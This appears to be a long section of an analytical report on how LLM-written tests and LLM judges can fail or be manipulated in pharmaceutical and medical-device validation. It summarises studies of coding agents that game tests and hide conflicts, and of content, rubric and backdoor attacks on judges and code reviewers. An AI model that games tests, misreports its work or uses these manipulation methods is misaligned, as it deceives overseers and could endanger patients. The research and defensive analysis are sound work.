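| Planted fault | Generated test (± 1 °C) | Altered test (± 3 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 110 °C | Caught | Caught |
| Stops heating after 10 minutes | Caught | Caught |
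| Holds 118.1 °C | Caught | Missed |
| Holds 123.5 °C | Caught | Missed |
| Swings between 119 and 123 °C | Caught | Missed |
| Raises no alarm outside the range | Missed | Missed |
| Raises the alarm but continues the cycle | Missed | Missed |
| Records the temperature every 5 minutes | Missed | Missed |
| Leaves changes out of the audit trail | Missed | Missed |
| Leaves the temperature out of the report | Missed | Missed |

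The generated test scores 5 ÷ (11 − 1), or 50 per cent, and the altered test scores 20 per cent. A script that returned a pass without running a cycle would score zero. Mutation testing can therefore expose every kind of emptied test described above, unlike a count of the requirements that have tests.

The score depends heavily on which faults the engineers choose. If they had planted only the first two, both tests would have scored 100 per cent. To expose a widened tolerance, they need to plant faults just outside the limits in the requirement. If the model that wrote the tests also chooses the faults, and works from the same manipulated document, it may place them all outside the false limits, where the altered test will catch them.

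Mutation testing also gives every fault the same weight, so an alarm that fails to sound counts no more than a missing line in a report. And it does not check whether the test's expected results are right. If the autoclave and its test both had the wrong target of 118 °C, the test could catch every planted departure from 118 °C and get a perfect score.

Vladimirov considers the method undesirable in a validated environment, where every change to the code needs a documented reason and an impact assessment. Using an isolated copy would largely answer this objection. But physical faults, such as a drifting sensor, are harder to plant, and a simulation may not reproduce them well.

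### How good generated tests are without an attacker

Sabotage is harder to spot because generated tests often contain honest mistakes. The best industrial evidence of this comes from a software company in the car industry. *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at the company that turned written test scenarios for an online shop into scripts. All 50 generated tests were valid code with thorough comments, but only 30 accurately reflected their scenarios.

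Of the other 20 tests, 12 were wrong because the model lacked context, four needed a fix of less than one line, and four were not worth repairing. With better inputs and the small fixes, 46 of the 50 were usable. One test also exposed a real discrepancy in the shop, where a button that should have been disabled was missing from the page. The tool was useful, but someone had to compare each test with its scenario to find the faulty ones.

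The study used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model now, and current models would probably do better, but the kind of error may last longer. Vladimirov cites work by Yang and colleagues (2024) on open-source models, in which between 34 and 62 per cent of generated tests were not valid code. Ordinary software rejects such tests automatically. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in tests that run but check the wrong thing.

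There is less evidence from regulated industries. Vladimirov's system generated 316 tests from synthetic documents, with one main run per document. A planned assessment by three experts did not take place. The dissertation's accuracy score measures only how well the tests cover the requirements, so a set of five tests as weak as GPT-4's duration check could count as fully accurate. Vladimirov also reports that controlled experiments with real validation documents are "conspicuously lacking" in the literature.

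Folorunsho and Reza found no approach that combined six desirable qualities, including traceability, thorough evaluation and control over hallucination. This makes sabotage hard to recognise because nobody knows how many weak tests to expect in an ordinary validation package. A reviewer who finds a tolerance of 3 °C will probably assume it is another drafting error and correct it, with no reason to ask where it came from.

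### Coding agents that cheat on their tests

A test can lose its value without an outside attacker. Coding agents, which are LLMs that edit files and run programs, often work on software until its tests pass. An agent can make the tests pass by fixing the software, but also by changing the tests or writing code that works only for the tested inputs. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking or cheating, terms that describe the behaviour without implying an intention to deceive.

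*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat by giving them tasks that they could not complete honestly. The researchers changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed the tests must have violated it. GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time on one set of realistic tasks with many files, but only 2.9 per cent of the time on simpler, single-file tasks with the same kind of altered test.

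Some agents edited the tests despite an instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised the tested input, gave different answers on successive calls, or made every comparison come out as equal. An equivalent autoclave alarm would sound at exactly 119.5 °C, because the test uses that temperature, but stay silent at 119 °C. The test would not have been tampered with, and the pass would be recorded accurately.

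Hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing code specifically for the tested inputs. Letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 per cent on one set of tasks, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

Newer models differ even more. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in the 600 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent of their trials. These three models identified the conflict in their reasoning 95 per cent of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27 per cent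 of the time. A validation team that read only the final reports would usually not have learned that a test was wrong.

Ozer and Nti also told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to the files. This had no statistically reliable effect on cheating. But when they added one sentence telling agents that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, no agent cheated in 280 further trials with seven models.

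This result suggests that much of the cheating was a response to unclear instructions. The agents were originally told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and they could not pass all the tests honestly. But clear instructions may not be enough for harder work. In *ImpossibleBench*, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 per cent on the simpler tasks, but a similar wording left it at 54 per cent on the realistic ones.

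A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the last. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measured the rate of rule violations among solutions that appeared to pass a software benchmark. The rate was 2 per cent for GPT-5.1 Codex, 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. It was 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. On a different benchmark, the rate was below 1 per cent for every model listed, including Fable 5, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

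The same model can also behave differently once it has a memory of earlier sessions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 modified tests on *ImpossibleBench* tasks at a rate of 21 per cent without a memory of earlier, harmless sessions and 68 per cent with one. For Fable 5, the rate rose only from 11 to 14 per cent. A company that checks a newly installed agent may therefore get results that no longer hold after months of use.

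In larger systems, tests of separate features can all pass even when the features do not work together. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features in realistic use. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between pass rates on the two sets grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent's compiler consisted largely of a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

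Zhao and colleagues describe the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too strong. An agent that tried to write correct software and failed would also produce a gap, and weaker models did have larger ones. Either way, the visible tests overstated how well the software worked.

Validation packages may be especially prone to this problem. A traceability matrix encourages one test per requirement, much like the visible tests in *SpecBench*. An autoclave could pass separate tests of its temperature control, alarm and report, and still fail to report an alarm that aborted a cycle. Performance qualification tests the whole system in routine use, so it is well suited to finding such a fault, provided the agent that wrote the software has not seen the qualification tests.

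## Attacks on models that judge results or review code

If a language model decides or suggests whether a test has passed, an attacker can use text that sways the model to turn a failing result into a pass, without weakening the test.

Suppose a contractor tests the autoclave's alarm and sends the manufacturer a log, a screenshot and a written account. According to the log, the alarm sounded as soon as the temperature fell to 119.5 °C, but the cycle ran for another four minutes before it stopped. The requirement calls for an alarm and an aborted cycle but sets no time limit for either. An LLM judge reads the submission and returns a pass or fail with a short reason.

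### The parts of a judge

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define an LLM judge as a function. In simplified notation, it is:

R = P(X, C)

X is the input the judge evaluates, C is the context that specifies how to evaluate it, P is the model, and R is the result, which may be a score, label, ranking or written reason. If X contains one item, the judge gives an absolute score or verdict. If it contains two, the judge picks the better one. If it contains more, the judge ranks them. Validation mostly needs absolute verdicts, because a test result has to meet a criterion rather than be better than another result.

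| Part | In the autoclave example | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| X | The log, the screenshot and the written account | The contractor |
| C | The acceptance criterion, the judge's instructions and any worked examples | Staff who write requirements or maintain the prompts |
| P | The model | Its vendor, or anyone who can tamper with its training data |

A content attack works through X, and an instruction attack changes C. The contractor can make only content attacks. A command to the judge in the written account is still a content attack, because the account is part of X. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) draws the same distinction but calls the two types "content-author" and "system-prompt" attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) instead divides attacks by how they work, and uses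 "content attack" to mean one that manipulates the material without giving a command.

An ordinary model receives X and C as one text, so a command in X can have the same effect as a change to C.

There is little research on these attacks. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works and selected 45 for detailed analysis. Only eight of the 45 study attacks on a judge, while most of the others use a judge to evaluate something else. The selection also favoured established researchers, since a preprint qualified only if one of its authors had more than 5,000 citations. None of the eight attack studies used production or validation records, so any conclusion about such records depends on how closely they resemble the essays, translations and program code used in the studies.

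### Commands, stock phrases and optimised text

The simplest content attack is a command to award a high score. Maloyan and Namiot tried this and three more elaborate attacks on five models, using 50 items from each of four tasks, including code review. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The simple command succeeded 57.5 to 66.7 per cent of the time against three open models, 32.4 per cent against GPT-4 and 29.8 per cent against Claude 3 Opus.

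One attack put a string of long, rare words in front of the command, and it did worse than the command alone on all five models. The trick came from the winning entry in a contest to make several LLM judges disagree about an essay. The best results came from an automated search that repeatedly altered the text and kept the versions that worked, which reached 73.8 per cent against the small model Gemma-3-4B.

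These figures are approximate. The results table gives 200 trials for each combination of model and attack, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.5 per cent, but some are not, such as 48.7 per cent. The models are also old, and the competition results described earlier suggest that the best current models rarely obey a planted command. A contractor who planted a command in a test report would probably fail, and would leave written proof of the attempt.

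Other attacks contain no command. Two from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because the judges they worked on are long out of date, but later work builds on both. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Raina and colleagues searched a small open model for short phrases that raised the score of any text, and found that phrases as short as four words also worked on larger models. They worked much better against absolute scores than against comparisons, which is a problem for validation because it normally relies on absolute verdicts.

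The other, JudgeDeceiver, used an optimisation algorithm to adjust the planted text step by step. The aim was to make the attacker's preferred verdict more likely, wherever the text appeared in the list of candidates, while keeping the wording natural. Its average success rate was 89 to 99 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the best handwritten text. Text optimised on an open model also succeeded 88 per cent of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet, which the attackers could not inspect.

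In a 2025 study that Al Masoud and colleagues also summarise, researchers submitted answers that consisted only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening for a worked solution. Judges that should have compared these with a correct answer accepted them in as many as 80 to 90 per cent of cases, probably because they solved the problem themselves instead of checking the submitted answer. Larger models did this more often.

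A similar failure is plausible with test evidence. If a report on an autoclave alarm test has all the right headings but no readings, an LLM judge might fill in the expected result based on how the alarm should behave. Ordinary software can easily detect such an empty report, unlike a subtle argument.

### What counts as a successful attack

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, using a benchmark of 15 attacks and 13 models. They generated deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task, checked by hand that the answers were poor, and measured whether each attack made the judge model rate them more favorably.

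The strongest attack was a fixed template that combined several tricks, such as unusual characters and a false sign that judging was already complete. On translations, it succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time when the judge scored a poor answer on its own and 51.1 per cent when the judge compared that answer with a good one. Most of the optimised attacks transferred badly between models, in contrast to the JudgeDeceiver results. However, Li and colleagues gave each search a fixed budget, and an attacker who searched for longer might do better.

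The gap between 94.6 and 51.1 per cent is partly a matter of definition. For single answers, Li and colleagues calculated an adjusted rise:

Adjusted rise = 0.1 × (score after − score before) − (measured quality after − measured quality before)

Answers are scored out of 10, and a separate measure rates text or code quality from 0 to 1. An attack counts as a success if the score, adjusted for any change in quality, rises at all. Raising an answer from 2 to 3 is therefore a success, even though the answer would still fail a pass mark of 7. An attack also succeeds if the score stays the same while the planted text lowers the answer's measured quality.

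Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.8 per cent of the time, but the average adjusted rise in score was 0.12, equivalent to about 1.2 points out of 10. Attacks on the open model gpt-oss-120B succeeded 92.1 per cent of the time, with an average rise equivalent to about 2.6 points. Models designed for reasoning had no consistent advantage.

A manufacturer needs to know how often an attack turns a failure into a pass, which depends on the pass mark. The comparison results come closer to measuring this because they count wrong choices, but they include cases in which the judge would have chosen the poor answer even without an attack.

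Results also varied by task. Across three attacks and four models, judges preferred the poor answer an average of 74.0 per cent of the time for summaries of code and 69.6 per cent for summaries of text, but only 28 to 31 per cent for logic, mathematics and factual recall. Li and colleagues suggest that superficial changes are harder to tell from real quality in a summary because it has no single correct form. By the same reasoning, a judge should be easier to mislead about whether an investigation report is adequate than about whether a reading is within its limits.

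Li and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud. Standard attacks barely affected it. They then had a model repeatedly rewrite a flawed answer, guided by the returned scores, and padded the result with repetitive, irrelevant text. The average of the detailed scores for the same flawed answer ranged from about 3 to 8 out of 10, depending on the amount of padding.

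This was a single answer, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. It is still a concern for batch records, which contain a lot of material irrelevant to a particular verdict. A company could test for the problem by adding harmless pages to a failing record and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Different verdict, same facts

The attacks described so far all add something that a careful reader could object to, such as a command, a meaningless phrase or padding. A persuasive comment on the evidence can also change a verdict, even if it is fully consistent with the record.

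In November 2026, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability, a choice from a list or a score. Such models resist commands well. In earlier work that they cite, explicit prompt injection steered only 1.8 per cent of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target. Their own attack works as follows:

1. A writer model receives the record, the question and the correct answer. It drafts comments that reinterpret a fact, add a step of reasoning, reinterpret the criterion or make a wrong answer look better supported.
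2. A second model, which does not know the correct answer, rejects any comment that adds a fact, contradicts the record, gives an order or claims authority.
3. Jev answers the question again with the surviving comments attached and labelled as external.
4. A search builds on the comments that moved the answer furthest, until the decision changes clearly or the attacker has used up 100 queries.

In the autoclave example, the contractor could point out in a comment that the cycle did end early and argue that this is what "abort" means. The contractor wouldn't have to alter the log or lie in the comment. The argument might work because the requirement doesn't specify how quickly the cycle must stop.

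Jev answered 216 questions correctly before the attack, and the comments reversed 75 of those decisions, or 34.7 per cent. A different model then rechecked the comments and found no violation in 65 of the 75 cases. Counting only those 65 gives a stricter rate of 30.1 per cent. Five other models were more vulnerable, with 47 to 67 per cent of their correct decisions reversed.

Wang and colleagues checked whether chance or new facts in the comments could explain the successful attacks. Asking Jev the same question again changed 1.4 per cent of its answers, so chance accounts for little. When they repeated each of the 75 successful attacks five more times, 72 worked every time. Two people examined the comments from 30 of the successful attacks without knowing which method had produced each one, and they never both found a new fact in the same comment.

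The check for new facts matters because a judge should change its decision when given relevant new facts. An earlier attack on Jev had a higher apparent success rate of 56.6 per cent, but 99 of its 125 successes involved new facts, so some of the changed decisions may have been correct given those facts.

The attack was most effective where the question called for an overall judgment. By the stricter measure, it reversed 59.7 per cent of decisions about long stories, 17.6 per cent of yes-or-no answers about a passage and 15.5 per cent of ratings of film reviews. Together with the differences between tasks that Li and colleagues found, this suggests that in quality work, a judge that decides whether a deviation is minor, or whether an investigation has found the real cause, is much more vulnerable than one that compares a reading with a limit, which should be hard to manipulate.

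The attackers in this experiment could see Jev's probabilities and try many comments on each question, so a contractor would find the attack harder. But a small model, with 12 billion parameters, wrote the comments. When Wang and colleagues used a stronger model on a subset of questions, the success rate on the stricter measure rose from 34 to 58 per cent.

The contractor also has an advantage over the commenters in the experiment, who were outsiders with no legitimate role in the decision. A contractor's explanation of an odd result is a normal and often necessary part of the evidence, so a manufacturer cannot simply tell the judge to disregard it.

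### Changes to the criteria

An attacker who can edit the judge's instructions can manipulate its verdicts more directly. Al Masoud and colleagues report that in Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, attacks on the instructions had an average success rate 15 percentage points higher than attacks through the judged text. This difference probably understates the danger from an insider with full control of the instructions, who could change the acceptance criterion itself. A judge that applied the false criterion perfectly would still give the wrong verdict.

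Even ordinary differences in the instructions can make a judge model easier to attack. Li and colleagues compared three widely used templates for judging instructions on the same translations. The table shows how often two models failed to choose the better translation when the worse one contained text that made the judging look finished.

| Template | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 37.5% | 6.7% |
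| Arena-Hard | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Google Vertex | 49.2% | 73.3% |

For each model, the worst template was more than 55 percentage points worse than the best. The review by Al Masoud and colleagues reports an effect of up to 40 points across 12 models, figures that may come from an earlier version of the benchmark. The template that was worst for Mistral was best for Llama, so a company cannot rely on someone else's results to choose a safe template.

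Both models are small and old, and newer ones may be less erratic. Even changes that may look like routine maintenance, such as rewording a template or replacing the model behind it, could undo the resistance that a company measured when it first approved the judge. Such changes therefore belong under change control, the procedure by which a company assesses changes to a validated system.

Repeating the original approval test might not reveal the damage. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, looked for changes to a judge's written criteria, or rubric, that would pass such a test and still cause errors elsewhere. They define the problem by two conditions:

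- Agreement with trusted verdicts on the benchmark falls by no more than a small tolerance, ε.
- Agreement with trusted verdicts on the target material falls by more than a set margin, τ.

For a manufacturer, the benchmark might be a set of old deviations that experts have classified, and the target might be deviations from a new production line. The judge would still classify the old deviations correctly but would misclassify more of the new ones, in a direction the attacker chose.

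Ding and colleagues found such rubrics by having a model revise the criteria in several rounds. In each round, they gave it real mistakes from the benchmark to correct. They also gave it cases from the target material that the judge had decided correctly, but presented these as mistakes. The model tried to fix both, so its revisions preserved good results on the benchmark and introduced errors on the target. Ding and colleagues then kept the rubrics that passed the benchmark and did the most harm.

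The most effective biased rubrics reduced the judge's accuracy on the target material by up to 9.5 per cent when it assessed helpfulness and by up to 27.9 per cent when it assessed harmlessness. Al Masoud and colleagues add that independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics above the originals, so a reviewer comparing the two might well have preferred the manipulated version.

The model that revised the rubrics had no indication that anything was wrong. An honest employee in a company could be in the same position. An attacker who controls the list of verdicts that "need correcting" could influence the criteria without permission to edit them.

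The percentages are weak evidence about quality records, because a rubric can redefine a broad idea like harmlessness in many ways, but not a limit of 121 °C ± 1 °C. The method also required trusted verdicts on a sample of the target material, which an outsider would rarely have. It is therefore most relevant to attacks by insiders and vendors, and to broad criteria such as "significant" or "adequately justified".

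Attackers can also target P, the model, which is the remaining part of the formula. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work in which tampering with 1 per cent of a judge's training examples tripled the score of an attacker's submissions that contained a particular trigger. The trigger might be an ordinary-looking word or style of writing, so inspecting X or C would not explain the false verdict. The researchers trained small open models themselves, so this is a risk chiefly for companies that adapt a judge with data they have not checked, or take one from a source they cannot vouch for.

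### Automated code review

Code review is the best available place to test these ideas in working quality assurance. Many software projects already use LLMs to examine each proposed change and recommend whether to accept it. Researchers can also measure the results reliably, because public databases list thousands of known security flaws and the changes that fixed them.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) first asked six models whether each of 497 files contained a security flaw. About half the files had a known flaw, and the rest were repaired versions. The study repeated each question with five prompts, ranging from a firm statement that the code was vulnerable to a firm statement that it was secure. The table shows the share of files that each model flagged as vulnerable with a neutral prompt and with the firm statement that the code was secure.

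| Model | Flawed files, neutral | Flawed files, "secure" | Repaired files, neutral | Repaired files, "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

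GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost every flawed file to flagging almost none. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell much less, and the drop was not statistically significant.

In the neutral results, however, most models also flagged nearly all the repaired files, so they hardly distinguished good code from bad. Some of those alarms were justified, because a repaired file can have other flaws, but the researchers found that three quarters of a sample of 240 were false. Even when a model correctly called a file vulnerable, it often identified the wrong problem. Opus 4.5 did so in 46 per cent of these cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 71 per cent.

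The false assurance therefore made the models less likely to flag any file, but not necessarily worse at telling flawed files from repaired ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the difference between how often it flagged flawed and repaired files grew from 1.7 to 20.6 percentage points. A company that tests a judge only on bad records would miss this problem. A judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score, and the company would learn nothing about how it reaches its verdicts.

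In this experiment, the false assurance was in the judge's instructions, which an outsider cannot normally change. The researchers then put it in the item being judged. They reversed the fixes for 33 published flaws from 20 open-source projects and submitted these changes for review in isolated copies of the projects. They sent 17 to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and 16 to CodeRabbit, a specialised review service.

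When the description only named the altered files, the two tools rejected 29 of the 33 changes. Stock claims, such as saying that an expert had written the code, made no reliable difference in 264 tests. They sometimes backfired because the reviewer treated the claim of authority as suspicious or detected that the description contradicted the code.

A tailored argument was far more effective. The researchers had an LLM write a description that explained why each change was necessary and safe. If the tool rejected the change, the LLM read the objections and rewrote the description, up to ten times. The tools approved 32 of the 33 changes. Four of those had already passed with the bare description, so the tailored descriptions reversed 28 of the 29 rejections.

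The researchers could usually reproduce the approvals. When they submitted the successful versions five more times, Claude Code approved them in 76 per cent of the repeats and CodeRabbit in 66 per cent. When they removed the descriptions, messages and comments, the tools again rejected all 28 changes, which confirms that this text rather than the code had changed the verdict.

Some of the arguments resembled the careful technical justifications found in validation reports. One included a formal proof, in set notation, that unauthorised access was impossible. The proof was wrong, but the reviewer gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. Another argued that a faulty safeguard was worse than none because it gave false confidence, but the safeguard was necessary.

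The attackers also exploited CodeRabbit's extra checks. In one case, CodeRabbit searched the code for a function that makes text safe to display. The attackers put the function's name in a comment, where it had no effect on the program. The search found the name, and CodeRabbit withdrew its objection. An automated check of a validation package could fail in the same way if it searched for "calibration certificate" and found the words in a sentence about a certificate that nobody had supplied.

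The one change that never passed contained a command that can run any code an attacker supplies, and CodeRabbit flagged it whatever the description said. The researchers attribute this to the tool's relatively simple reasoning. If they are right, a reviewer that applies a fixed rule may be safer for some checks than one that weighs arguments.

Attackers can also place false claims inside the code. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) used misleading comments to hide 125 real flaws from four LLM-based detectors, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against each. Comments containing invented results from testing tools were among the most persuasive.

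These findings apply almost directly to the software that runs regulated equipment. Each change to a validated system comes with a documented reason and an impact assessment, which are much like the descriptions in the experiment. If the autoclave's vendor removed a check from the control software and argued persuasively that it was redundant, an LLM reviewer might agree.

The comparison with batch records is looser. A code reviewer has the whole program and can, in principle, test any claim about it, whereas a judge reading a batch record cannot examine the batch and so may have even less basis for rejecting a convincing explanation. But open-source projects often publish their review settings, which let the attackers practise on an exact copy of the reviewer, an advantage a supplier would seldom have.

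### Repeated attempts

The code review attack relied heavily on repeated attempts. The tailored descriptions reversed some rejections on the first try, but the rest took up to ten rounds of revision. Each round cost less than two dollars, and the project's maintainers would have seen only the final version.

A contractor without a copy of the judge could still learn how to manipulate it from real submissions. Manufacturers normally explain why they reject a test report, and contractors use the explanation to correct the report and send it again. A dishonest contractor could use the same feedback to find an argument that the judge accepts.

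An attacker can succeed through repeated attempts even if each one is unlikely to work. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a failing result 2 per cent of the time, and its errors on separately worded reports are independent. The chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Real errors would not be fully independent, since a judge that detects a problem once will often detect it again, so the chance could be lower. It could also be higher if the attacker learns from each rejection.

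Research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce harmful content, provides evidence for this effect. Researchers often use one LLM to judge whether an attack on another has worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of such judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Attacks that generated many answers and kept the ones the judge rated as successful were especially likely to select answers it had misjudged, so their published success rates were too high.

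The human labellers saw only answers that one automated judge had already marked as harmful. This made the sample unusually difficult, so the same judges would probably do better on ordinary material. The finding also has limited bearing on the attack success rates given above, because most of them depend on whether a judge's score or verdict changed, not on a second model's opinion.

A manufacturer's test report is more convincing if it passes on the first submission than if it passes on the twentieth, but an inspector cannot tell which happened if the validation package contains only the final version.

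## How a corrupted check could harm patients

A corrupted check harms a patient only if the product has a real defect and both the check and every later safeguard miss it. The three hypothetical cases below trace a laboratory result, a complaint and a software test from the model's error to a patient.

### A batch released despite a failed test

Suppose a contract laboratory tests a sample from one batch of a manufacturer's skin cream and finds more bacteria than the product's limits allow, which is called an out-of-specification result. The laboratory fears losing the contract. It gives the true count in an appendix to its report, but adds a sentence that leads the manufacturer's LLM to leave the count out of the batch summary. If anyone asks later, the laboratory can point out that it reported the result.

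| Link | What goes wrong | What else would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Bacteria get into the cream | Tests of the ingredients, cleaning, and controls during production |
| Laboratory | The report contains the high count and the misleading sentence | Any separate alert that the laboratory sends about a failed result |
| Summary | The LLM leaves out the count | Ordinary code that compares the laboratory's data with the limit |
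| Release | The quality unit approves the batch | A reviewer's reading of the original report |
| Sale | Pharmacies sell the cream | Later tests of stored samples, complaints and a recall |
| Use | A patient with broken skin gets an infection | The cream's preservative, the patient's immune system and prompt treatment |

In this example, the laboratory test worked, but the information was lost between the test and the decision. The safeguards at the summary and release stages help only if they use the laboratory's data, so a second reviewer who reads the same summary adds no protection.

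The closest evidence for the summary stage comes from the quality control trials of Watson and colleagues, where attempts to suppress findings succeeded 78 per cent of the time. Across all six tasks, however, suppression succeeded only 5 per cent of the time against Claude. The researchers did not check whether the models produced correct records without an attack, so some of the missing findings may have been ordinary omissions.

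### A complaint that influences its own classification

In the second case, an insulin pump has a faulty button that sometimes registers one press as two. A patient receives a double dose and loses consciousness. The distributor that forwards the complaint has a warehouse full of these pumps and wants to avoid a recall. It reports the facts correctly but presents the event as a question about how to use the pump and says that extra training has resolved it.

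1. Intake. The manufacturer's LLM files the complaint as a routine query. A fixed rule that sends every report of unconsciousness to a nurse would prevent this, whatever the model concluded.
2. Assessment. No doctor or engineer sees the complaint. Staff might find it by checking a random sample of routine queries, but a 5 per cent sample would miss it 95 per cent of the time.
3. Trend analysis. The manufacturer counts complaints about the button and sees no pattern. For this to happen, complaints from other distributors, service records and inspections of returned pumps would also have to reveal nothing.
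4. Outside warning. The regulator hears nothing from the manufacturer. The patient or a doctor could still report the event to it directly.
5. Further use. The same fault gives another patient a double dose. The patient, a relative or a glucose monitor would have to miss the falling blood sugar.

A common fault would be hard to hide in this way. If the model misfiled half of all such complaints, each independently of the others, the chance that it misfiled all of the first five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. But if one distributor used the same wording in all five, the model would probably treat them alike, and the chance of misfiling them all could be close to 50 per cent. A rare fault is easier to hide, because the first complaint may be the only warning for months.

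An attacker could also try to make complaints look more urgent than they are. If a competitor got hundreds of trivial reports classified as urgent, the nurses and engineers would take longer to reach the serious ones, even though no report was hidden.

### Device software that passes a corrupted test

In the third case, an infusion pump must refuse to deliver a strong painkiller faster than 10 millilitres an hour. In a new version of the software, the limit works when a nurse starts an infusion but not when a nurse changes the rate of one already running. The supplier of this part of the software states in its manual that testing the limit at the start of an infusion is enough. An LLM uses the manual to write the test, and the pump passes it.

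The manufacturer has several other chances to find the fault before release. Programmers run their own tests, and colleagues review the code. A hazard analysis should identify overdose as a danger and require separate protection, such as a second processor that can stop the motor. In the hospital, a nurse may notice the wrong rate, and a monitor may show that the patient's breathing has slowed.

Some of these safeguards may depend on the same manual. An LLM that reviews the code could accept the supplier's claim, just as the code reviewers in the experiments described earlier accepted well-argued descriptions. The traceability matrix would show a test for the requirement. A hospital that repeats the manufacturer's test before using the pump would get the same misleading pass.

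Harm also requires a mistake at the bedside, such as a nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0. This is unlikely in any one infusion, but every pump with the new version has the same fault. If 5,000 pumps each deliver 200 infusions a year, and a nurse makes this mistake while changing the rate in one infusion out of 100,000, it will happen about ten times a year on a pump that lacks the limit. The fault remains until someone finds it and installs a correction, unlike a contaminated batch, which eventually runs out or expires.

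The complaint and the pump software are thought experiments. They rest on how such systems generally work, not on any recorded attack.

### How manipulation changes a risk score

Manufacturers often rank risks with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways in which a process could fail and scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D). It then multiplies the scores to get a risk number:

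Risk number = S × O × D

A high detectability score means that a failure is hard to detect. In a version of the scale that appears in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies FMEA to university exams, a score of 2 stands for a "very high" chance of detection and 9 for a "remote" one. A severity of 9 is "serious", and an occurrence of 2 is "remote". The contaminated cream might score as follows:

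| Situation | S | O | D | Risk number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check works | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Someone has manipulated the check | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| The supplier also becomes less careful | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 |

In the second row, only detection has failed; the cream is no more likely to be contaminated, and the contamination is no more dangerous. The third row also allows for a supplier having less reason to prevent bad lots when it knows they will pass.

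Some methods of risk assessment would not show this change. The European Medicines Agency's edition of the international *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and notes that some tools also consider detectability. A company that scores only how often contamination occurs and how serious it is will get the same result whether or not the check works. It needs to estimate how often contaminated cream would reach a patient.

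The risk number also has a well-known mathematical weakness, explained in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012). The scores are ranks, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. The manipulated check is therefore not necessarily 4.5 times as risky, even though 162 is 4.5 times 36. Very different risks can get the same number. A very slight problem (2) that occurs very often (9) and usually escapes detection (9) also scores 162.

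Actual probabilities don't have this problem. Suppose one batch in 1,000 is contaminated, the LLM check misses 1 per cent of contaminated batches, and a separate human review misses 10 per cent of those that get past the LLM. Multiplying these gives one contaminated release per million batches. The table shows what happens if an attacker makes the LLM miss 90 per cent of contaminated batches.

| Situation | Contaminated batches released per million |
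|---|---|
| Both checks work | 1 |
| The LLM misses 90 per cent, and the reviewer uses the original data | 90 |
| The LLM misses 90 per cent, and the reviewer relies on its summary | 900 |

These inputs are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate them because past error rates do not show how often someone will attack. But the calculation shows how much the result depends on whether the second check is independent of the first.

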